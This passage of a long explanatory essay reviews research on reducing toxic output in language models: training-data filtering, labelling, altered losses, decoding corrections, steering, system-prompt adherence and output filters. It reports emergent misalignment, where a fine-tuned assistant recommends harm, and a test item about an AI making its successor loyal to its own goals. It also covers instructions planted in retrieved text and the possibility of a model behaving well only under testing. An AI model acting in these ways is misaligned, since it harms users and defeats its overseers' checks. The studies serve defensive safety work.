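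Emergent misalignment, then, is new mainly in connecting old material to the assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. A base model can write a villain's lines in a story, but nothing in particular leads it to recommend antifreeze to someone who asks for marriage advice. The misalignment is therefore not a return to the base model's behaviour, because the base model did not behave this way.

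The loss of safety training is the least certain contributor to emergent misalignment. It can't be necessary, because the helpful-only GPT-4o became misaligned with no safety training to lose, but weaker refusal features and the mild effects of harmless human text suggest that it sometimes contributes. How much it contributes probably varies with the model and training method, and no experiment has yet measured this.

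## Does cleaning the training data work better?

A base model learns abusive language from its pretraining text, so before training starts, developers can try deleting the toxic parts, rewriting them or labeling them as harmful. They can also leave the toxic parts in and adjust the loss so that the model reads them without learning to produce them. Researchers usually have to pretrain a new model to test each variation properly, which is expensive. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

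### Deleting toxic text

Suppose people answer a certain kind of provocative post abusively 30% of the time, and a filter deletes nine out of ten abusive replies but no civil ones. Of every 100 replies, 3 abusive and 70 civil ones remain, so a model that predicts the filtered data well would produce abuse about 4% of the time. In practice, filters often delete whole pages, so the model also loses examples of people responding politely to abuse.

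In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on a billion tokens of web text, then pretrained them again after replacing the toxic documents with clean ones. They gave each model openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* and sampled 25 continuations per opening. For a model with a billion parameters, the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 59% to 36%. On toxic openings alone, it fell from 85% to 51%. A cruder filter, which removed documents containing banned words, reduced the overall share only to 45%.

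Deletion helps, but it leaves a lot of toxicity behind. These figures are also a best case, because the same classifier selected the documents to delete and scored the output.

### Deleting dangerous knowledge

Deletion has worked better against specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about hazardous biology from the text used to pretrain models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. In one version, a classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text.

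The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. In Christ Church, Oxford's *Professor Gal and colleagues make major advance in open-source AI safety*, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". This is a little too strong, since enough further training would presumably teach the model the material. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tested withstood an attack that combined further training with such information in the prompt.

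This result probably doesn't apply to toxic language. A model can't infer a specialist fact from unrelated text, so an attacker has to supply the fact again. Insults use common words and need no expertise, so a model trained on few of them could probably learn to produce them from a small number of examples. Atil and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they tried to erase toxicity from finished models.

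Removing material from the training data can have only a modest effect even on a leading model's knowledge. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with public weights. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot did this by removing hacking material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%.

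The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of its improvement over the earlier model. This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which Moonshot did not want to remove. The scores also don't show how easily someone could restore the lost ability with further training.

### Rewriting and labelling

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several methods in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and kept the text that scored 0.

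They had another language model rewrite text that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining why the subject was sensitive. One original page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with little comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and why people committed them. The rewritten text totaled about 100 billion tokens.

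They turned the worst text, which scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson, so that the training data would also include the same principles outside conversations.

Finally, they labelled harmful text by inserting a special warning token at about 5% of the positions in it, and the model learned to predict this token where the text was harmful. When the finished model writes, the software checks how probable the warning token is after each of several possible continuations and discards the half where it is most probable. This uses next-token prediction, because a model that predicts the label well can also detect harmful text.

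The best-known result is a fall in attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, from 38.8% to 8.4%. The team gave the models ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems before measuring attack success. The figures therefore show how well the safety training survived harmless fine-tuning. All the models had seemed similarly safe before that fine-tuning. The table shows how attack success changed as the team added each method.

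| Pretraining data | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning labels added and used during writing | 8.4% |

Deleting harmful text alone made the results slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Of the four additions, the labels contributed most, a fall of nearly 12 points, followed by the rewritten text with about 10. They credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but by their own figures the lessons contributed only about 5 points, the least of the four. The order in which the methods were added may also matter, since a later one has less left to improve.

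The labels had to be in the training data from the start. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only in fine-tuning, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30%. Part of the protection comes from software that checks for the warning token, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without that check.

Before any post-training, the model pretrained on ordinary text completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. After safety training and then training on mathematics, the ordinary model's rate was back up to nearly 39%. This appears to support the claim that old patterns return, although the two tests worded the requests differently. Both tests measured compliance with harmful requests, not unprompted abuse.

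### Why toxic data can make a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered web dataset, plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, in steps of 5 percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so any harm could not come from a smaller amount of clean data.

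The base models generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan text grew, but they became easier to correct. The best results mostly came at a share of about 10%. The table compares the 10% model with the one trained only on C4. The scores come from Perspective API, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text.

| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
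|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Li, Chen and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a network stores features. A network has to represent more features than it has independent directions, so some features must share directions. They measure a feature's entanglement as the similarity between its direction and the closest direction of any other feature. The measure is 0 if the two directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line.

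Entanglement makes it harder to reduce toxicity without changing other traits. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a similarity of 0.8 to the direction for informal speech. Moving the model's activity one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units away from informality, making the model's writing stilted. If the similarity were 0.2, the same correction would move it only 0.2 units away from informality.

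Some entanglement is unavoidable. If a network packs N features into M dimensions, and N is larger than M, the highest entanglement must be at least

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

The team built a toy network with 12 features in 4 dimensions, for which the minimum entanglement is 0.43. They made some features rare in the training data, and these were more entangled than the rest. Adding more examples of them reduced their entanglement towards the average. A model trained on little abuse may likewise store toxicity in a direction that it mostly uses for something else.

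The evidence from the larger models is consistent with this, but less direct. The team trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from different parts of each network. In the model with 25% 4chan text in its training data, these classifiers were only slightly more accurate on average, but more of them were highly accurate. The highly accurate ones matter because steering works best on the parts of the network that represent toxicity most clearly.

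The table makes strong steering look better than it is, because strong steering also damages the model's general ability to predict text. It raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. A fairer comparison is between the clean model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering, which had a loss of 2.85. The 4chan model scored far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.3 against 13.3). Direct preference optimisation provides better evidence that toxic data helps, because it left the two models with nearly the same loss.

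This doesn't mean that developers should add 4chan posts to their data. Ordinary web text already contains abuse, so filtering less might bring the same benefit. The approach also works only if somebody applies the correction. If a user removes the steering or the instruction from an open model, the version trained on 4chan is more toxic than the one trained without it. We also don't know whether its advantage after preference training would last through later fine-tuning on harmless material.

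### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Another reason to keep toxic text is that language models need to recognise abuse. Companies use them to moderate forums, and a chatbot can't respond sensibly to a hateful message that it doesn't recognise as abusive. Li, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

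Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to recognize text and to produce it at the same time, because the model both reads each token and learns to predict it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by changing the loss. A classifier marks the toxic passages, and the model then trains as usual on all the other tokens, including those that come after a toxic passage. To predict a reply such as "That's a cruel thing to say", the model has to interpret the insult before it, even though it isn't trained to predict the insult.

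The researchers tried two ways of treating the toxic tokens. One ignores them when calculating the loss. The other adds a penalty of

−ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the toxic token. If p is 0.01, the penalty is only about 0.01, but if p is 0.9, it is about 2.3. The penalty therefore pushes the model away from abuse that it was likely to write.

To reduce computation, the team took a nearly finished billion-parameter model and changed only the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining data. About 5% of this text came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to test how well it separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

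The original model, which was not trained on any of the Reddit text, wrote the least toxic output but was the worst at recognising toxicity. A model trained on the Reddit text in the ordinary way recognised toxicity better but wrote much more toxic output. Both new methods improved recognition more than ordinary training did, with far less toxic output. These advantages remained after further training to follow instructions. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement apparently required training on real abuse.

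The penalty also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, perhaps because it discouraged the style of the forum as well as the abuse. Ignoring the toxic tokens avoided this problem.

In a second experiment, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the forbidden tokens. After ordinary training, the model used an author's name in 34% of its answers. This fell to 4% when the researchers excluded the names from the loss and to under 2% when they penalised them. The model still learned many of the facts, though its share of fully correct answers fell from 28% to 21–22%. This suggests that a model can learn about something without becoming likely to say it.

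The method still depends on a classifier to mark the toxic passages, so a model will learn to write any contemptuous text the classifier misses. The model also ends up with a good internal representation of toxicity, which someone might be able to exploit. The researchers leave tests against deliberate attacks to future work.

### Tracing toxic output to its source

Developers can search the training data for text that makes the model more toxic, even if it doesn't seem toxic itself. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of training text counted for slightly more. Researchers compare how training on that text would change the model's weights with the change that would make a collection of toxic continuations more probable. The text gets a high score if both changes are in a similar direction. The full calculation also corrects for how strongly the loss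 responds to changes in different weights, but researchers can only approximate this correction in a large model.

The standard version worked badly when Coalson and colleagues tried it. Removing up to 10% of the training data, starting with the highest-scoring documents, reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the data reduced it by a third but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. One problem was that high-scoring documents were full of punctuation and words such as "the", which are common in all text, toxic or not.

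They therefore subtracted each text's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones, and scored single tokens instead of whole documents. They selected about 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the highest-scoring ones. During training, they penalised the model for giving the selected tokens a high probability, instead of deleting them as before, and trained it as usual to predict the others.

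With this method, the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell to 6.5% in the billion-parameter model, compared with 36% after deletion. On a separate classifier for subtler insults and stereotypes, the figure fell from 56% without any treatment to 23%, compared with 41% after deletion. But the two methods differ both in which text they select and in what they do with it, so the penalty could account for much of the gain.

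The treatment made the model worse at ordinary prediction, lowering the typical probability it gave to the true next token from about 5.3% to 4.5%. Coalson and colleagues largely avoided this decline by applying the method to already pretrained models. The average toxicity score of the worst continuation still fell by a factor of three to five.

They also say that their models lack the toxic representations found in others, but one of their own tests casts doubt on this. They found the direction in the treated model's activity that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. When they pushed the activity far enough against this direction, every opening led to toxic output. They interpret the direction as suppressing toxicity. If so, the model could still write abuse but had learned to suppress it.

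### Changing what models read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of harmful training text: stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on many of these might learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave the same way. To test this, they pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

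The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they used a word list to remove nearly everything about AI, from HAL 9000 to research papers, and this removed about 9% of documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text with about 1% machine-written documents added. One model's added documents described AIs that misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs that considered misbehaving and chose not to.

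Each test question addressed the model as an AI and described a situation with two possible actions. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The team based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts, and the machine-written documents covered the situations in these questions. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The last column gives the results on the article and podcast questions after all the models had received the same post-training, with a system prompt calling for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

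| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Nearly all removed, then well-behaved AIs added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both was only slightly better than adding the good examples alone. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the models had learned more than the answers to particular situations. Most of the benefit remained after post-training even when the team added the good documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. The method lowered scores on tests of general ability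 by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text shows that the model had only a weak preference for the good action. The questions are also much simpler than the situations a working AI system faces. The word list removed so much neutral text that we can't attribute the result in the table's second row to the loss of frightening stories alone.

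The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining ended up better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li, Chen and colleagues found, in which bad examples make the behaviour easier to correct later. But exposure to bad examples does not reliably help. When the team added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the model stayed worse after post-training, at about 42%.

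The team also fine-tuned the finished models on about 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and programming conversations. The models roughly kept their post-training rates rather than drifting back towards those of their base models. This is evidence against elasticity as a general rule. It also contrasts with the experiments by Maini and colleagues, in which mathematics training reduced refusals. But the two teams measured different behaviour, and training on multiple-choice questions may have helped keep the models' answers stable on a multiple-choice test.

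Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pretraining was consistently better than the others. For example, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

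Tice and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the persona account suggests one. On that account, the added documents changed how the models predicted an AI assistant would behave, and the fine-tuning then supplied direct evidence that this assistant gives dangerous advice. Even the model trained on almost no text about AI had been trained on plenty about reckless and malicious people, which it could use to fill in the rest of the character. Vetter and colleagues traced harmful features to stories and fan pages about villains, so to remove this material, a developer would have to delete a good deal of fiction, and probably history and news as well.

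## How well do instructions and filters work once a model is trained?

Most companies that use a language model did not train it and cannot change what it learned. They can still write instructions for it, alter the probabilities used to choose each token, adjust the model's internal activity as it writes, or check its replies before anyone reads them.

### Following the system prompt

To test a system prompt, researchers usually put a rule in it and then have a user ask for something that would break the rule. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) did this with 32 versions of recent models. On average, they followed the rule in 84.6% of these conflicts. When the user's request was compatible with the rule, the models passed 96.6% of the tests.

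Limits on topics and opinions, the rules most relevant to toxic output, held 93.8% of the time. That is still weak protection for a chatbot that users can provoke repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 6.2% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once.

Operators can improve these figures by writing firmer rules. On a set of direct challenges, the model followed plainly worded rules 78.3% of the time. When McCauley and colleagues added lines telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, compliance rose to 93.2%, cutting failures by about two thirds.

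Averages hide large differences between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with pairs of rules that no reply could satisfy together, such as writing in plain prose and writing in a data format. One rule was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) ran a similar test with questions about images.

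| Test | System rule kept, no conflict | System rule kept, user contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| McCauley and colleagues, average of 32 models | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues, range of 8 models | 94% or more | 10% to 96% |
| Yeo and Kim, GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Yeo and Kim, Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% |

Model size does not explain the differences. Larger Gemma 4 models gave the system prompt more weight than smaller ones, but among the Qwen models that Yeo and Kim tested, the largest gave in to users most often. Adding a rule also lowered every model's accuracy, even though the rule did not conflict with the question. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 52.4%.

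Developers can train models to follow the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, using reinforcement learning. A second model kept writing messages to make GPT-5-Mini break simple rules, such as a ban on swearing, and a program checked whether it had. After training, GPT-5-Mini's score on separate tests of conflicts between system prompt and user rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Training also cut its rate of unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy. Users liked its style slightly less after the training.

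Even a long and careful prompt leaves some problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looked for odd habits that models pick up from their post-training data. It reports that the system prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude models made these habits much rarer but did not remove them.

### Instructions hidden in other text

Chatbots also read web pages, emails and posts, which can contain instructions too. McCauley and colleagues planted some in text that models retrieved while working on a user's task. On average, the models ignored the planted instructions only 69.6% of the time, so outside text misled them about twice as often as a user's direct request did.

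One of the models was a version of Grok 4.20, a successor to the model in the July 2025 incident. It resisted users well, keeping the system rule 92.7% of the time. But with no warning about outside text, it ignored instructions planted in it only 31.0% of the time, compared with 88.9% when the system prompt included a detailed warning. xAI had used a similar remedy in 2025, when it told Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

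These results support Hall's remark that chatbots are riskier when they take in live information. They also show that an instruction can remove much of the risk, at least in some models.

### Do models understand their system prompts?

Hall told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand" their system prompts. If he meant that models do not follow their prompts exactly, the evidence supports him. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, had already found that models often overlooked relevant rules in their prompts. The best models have since become much more reliable, but no model in the tests above resisted users perfectly.

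A model can break a rule even when it can restate that rule correctly. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with firm limits, for example on budget, and then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more ambitious. When asked, the models restated the limits with about 97% accuracy. Yet human raters found a violation in 37% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 8% of those written in a single reply. The limits in this experiment came from a brief, not a system prompt.

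Balp-Straffon and colleagues found something similar inside Llama 3.1 8B, which sided with the user over the system prompt in most conflicts. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity just before it replied predicted with 97% accuracy which rule the model would follow, compared with 80% when using only the rules in conflict and their wording. Shifting this activity in four of the conflicts raised the share of replies that obeyed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The model evidently had some internal record of the conflict but usually resolved it the wrong way.

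Hall was therefore right about reliability, but next-word prediction explains the failures poorly. All of these models write one token at a time, yet they range from almost always following the system prompt to almost never following it.

The tests also do not cover the kind of failure Grok had. They use clear rules and count disobedience as failure. Grok's instruction to match the tone of a thread was vague, and the harm came from following it too far. Training a model to obey its system prompt more strictly would not prevent this kind of harm and might make a badly written prompt more dangerous.

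### Changing the probabilities

An operator who can see a model's token probabilities can change them before the software draws a token. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, did this with two helper models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on public comments that at least half of the human raters had called toxic, and another on comments that no rater had. At every step, all three models give each possible token a score, and the method computes

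main model's score + α × (non-toxic helper's score − toxic helper's score)

where α sets the strength of the correction. These scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so the same rule in terms of probabilities is

new probability ∝ main model's probability × (non-toxic helper's ÷ toxic helper's)^α

Suppose only two words can come next. The main model gives an insult a probability of 0.3 and a civil word 0.7. The non-toxic helper gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the toxic helper gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and α is 2. The insult's weight becomes 0.3 × (0.05 ÷ 0.4)², or about 0.005, and the civil word's becomes 0.7 × (0.95 ÷ 0.6)², or about 1.75. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the insult a probability of about 0.003, roughly a hundredth of the original 0.3.

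The helper models do not need to generate good text, because only the difference between them matters. Whatever they have in common, such as grammar and subject matter, cancels out, and the main model supplies those.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 harmless openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. It reduced the share that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52% to 13%. The text became somewhat less natural by one measure, as the typical probability that a larger model gave each token fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, but human raters found it as fluent as before. The same helpers worked on a version of GPT-3, although the researchers could see only its 100 most probable tokens at each step. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train a useful helper.

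*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* repeated the experiment in 2026 on the smallest GPT-2. With one continuation per opening, the share of toxic output fell from 4.2% to zero. The researchers then tried prompts from ToxiGen, which express contempt for minorities without using rude words, and 1.5% of the continuations counted as toxic.

The formula explains why the method is weaker on such text. In a sentence claiming that some group is poor because its members don't value education, no single word is much more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones, so the two helpers give each word similar probabilities. The ratio of those probabilities is then close to 1, and the correction does almost nothing. The failures in the replication included stereotypes presented as statistics, coded language and insulting compliments.

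The 1.5% is hard to interpret, though. The team did not run the uncorrected model on the ToxiGen prompts, so we don't know how much the method helped there. They also scored the text with Perspective API, which often misses this kind of hatred, so the true rate could be higher.

The correction also made text generation about ten times slower, taking 2 seconds for 20 tokens instead of 0.2. Running three models of the same size should take only about three times as long, so better software could probably remove much of the slowdown. Generation took 3.2 seconds on the ToxiGen prompts, where the limit was 30 tokens instead of 20. The higher limit would account for most of the increase, though the researchers attribute it to the difficulty of the prompts.

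### Adjusting the input

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a method that changes the lists of numbers representing the prompt's words inside the network, without changing the words themselves or directly adjusting the model's probabilities. The method makes small random changes to these numbers, has the model write a continuation for each version, and scores the results for toxicity. It then moves the numbers in the direction that lowered the score and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5.

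They tested it on GPT-2 with 1,199 of the most provocative openings, taking three continuations of each. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. DExperts reduced it only to 56.2%. One reason may be that the test nearly always used the most probable token, and DExperts chooses only among tokens that are already likely under the main model. Its output was almost as predictable as the original model's, which suggests that DExperts had changed the text very little.

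The 0.3% is limited evidence of the method's success, because the method keeps working until Perspective API rates the text acceptable, and the test uses Perspective API too. Saglam and Kalogerias also scored the results with a different classifier. On GPT-2, their method's average worst score was 0.114, barely better than the 0.121 of an older method that steers each token with a trained scoring model. Their method's advantage was larger on two of the other three models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B.

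Fluency fell moderately, with the typical probability per token dropping from 24% to 18%. Speed is a bigger problem. The process took 9 seconds per prompt on average for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1 second for the older method. Half of the prompts took little more than 3 seconds, but the most toxic ones needed many more attempts.

### Steering internal features

Another option is to steer a model's internal activity away from toxicity. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) fed swear words and slurs to GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B to see which features activated, and checked by hand that those features were relevant.

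Turning off a toxic feature reduced toxicity only moderately. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction worked much better, and at high strength it brought GPT-2's toxicity score close to zero. But by then nearly all of GPT-2's text was incoherent, and incoherent text can easily get a low toxicity score. Gemma's score fell to 0.11, and its text mostly stayed as fluent as before. Goyal and colleagues do not know whether the models differed because Gemma is larger or because its features came from a different kind of network.

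GPT-2 stayed more coherent when the researchers steered it only where a toxic feature was active, but this removed less of the toxicity. GPT-2 and Gemma both kept most of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, even at the highest steering strength. A chatbot version of Gemma could still explain why racial slurs are harmful, with some of the offensive words censored or garbled, which is close to what an operator would want.

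The main difficulty is finding the right features. When the researchers divided Gemma's activity into 65,000 features instead of 16,000, toxicity spread across several narrower features, and suppressing the best of them worked less well. They also chose features by their response to crude language, so the method could miss contempt expressed in polite words, as DExperts does.

### Filters and moderators

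An output filter checks a finished reply and either sends or blocks it. It works with any model, and the operator can replace it without changing anything else, but it can only block what it detects.

Saglam and Kalogerias cite a finding that Perspective API, at its usual threshold of 0.5, agrees with human raters 88% of the time. This is weak evidence of how well a filter would perform on a real chatbot, where toxic replies are rare. If one reply in a thousand is toxic, a filter that never blocked anything would agree with the raters 99.9% of the time.

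Operators need to know both what share of toxic replies the filter catches and what share of harmless ones it blocks. Suppose a filter catches 90% of toxic replies and blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million replies, 1,000 of them toxic, it would stop 900 toxic replies and let 100 through. It would also block 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one blocked reply in twelve would be toxic. A lower threshold would catch more toxic replies but also block more harmless ones, probably including more of those in African-American English, which these classifiers already flag too often.

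Filters built on language models can use more context than older classifiers, but they also make mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* reviews research in which GPT-4o often misread hatred expressed through metaphor, and two purpose-built safety models, ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard, often classed it as harmless. Other researchers trained a model to write harmful text that classifiers would pass, so a determined opponent can search for text that filters miss. An AI judge also missed most violations in Kruthof's study, which involved a different task. It caught only 5 of the 30 proposals in which people had found a broken rule, although it correctly passed 77 of the other 79.

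Human moderators are better able than filters to recognise irony, coded language and reclaimed slurs. But they disagree with one another, so Liu and colleagues left out comments that only a minority of raters had called toxic. Researchers judge classifiers against human ratings, so they have no simple error rate for the moderators themselves. Moderators also cannot read millions of replies before a chatbot sends them. If they review only what a filter has blocked, they can release harmless text but never see the abuse that got through. They can estimate how much abuse the filter misses by reading a random sample of the replies it did not block.

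### Hall's advice

In his conference talk, Hall defined risk as the likelihood that something bad happens multiplied by the harm it would cause. His advice for reducing risk was mostly practical.

He recommended starting with past incidents, because they show which failures to expect even without a theory of how a model works. Tay's failure, for example, was useful to anyone launching another public chatbot, even one that worked quite differently.

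Hall also warned against relying on people who try to trick the model by hand. They give some idea of the worst it can do, but they cannot type enough prompts to find rare failures. If a model fails on one prompt in a thousand, 50 prompts have about a 5% chance of revealing it, while 3,000 have a 95% chance. He suggested having one language model write large numbers of random prompts to test another. These odds are the same whether the model being tested reasons or only imitates. But the prompts have to cover the situations the chatbot will encounter, and random questions might never include a thread full of neo-Nazis. Testing by hand remains useful for finding such situations, which a program can then vary thousands of times.

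He also wanted to limit session length, because many incidents came out of very long sessions. He asked why anyone needed a three-week chat with a chatbot, and suggested restarting it after a day or an hour. Some evidence supports this. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the system prompt makes up less and less of the text. Restarting also removes any bad replies that the model would otherwise continue from.

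A one-hour limit may come too late, however, because people can get through eight rounds in a few minutes. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off and that reminding the model of its goal reduces it. What users say also matters. Kruthof's models broke more limits when users kept demanding improvements than when they typed "Continue" the same number of times. Session limits would have done little to help with Grok in July 2025, because it was replying to public threads where others had already set the tone.

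Finally, Hall said that operators must be able to switch a system off quickly, and that this is harder than it sounds. The person with the authority to do it may be on a different continent from the person who knows how. xAI stopped Grok's text replies, but it said the faulty update had been running for 16 hours. A faster shutdown would have limited the damage, whatever caused the posts.

Some of Hall's other advice does depend on his view of what language models are. He would not use them to make decisions, because he thinks they guess the next word, but a company can measure how often a model's decisions are right. He also thought it a waste of money to prepare for systems that try to acquire resources or avoid being shut down. If he is wrong about that, a model might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, and random testing and the off switch would be less dependable than he assumed.
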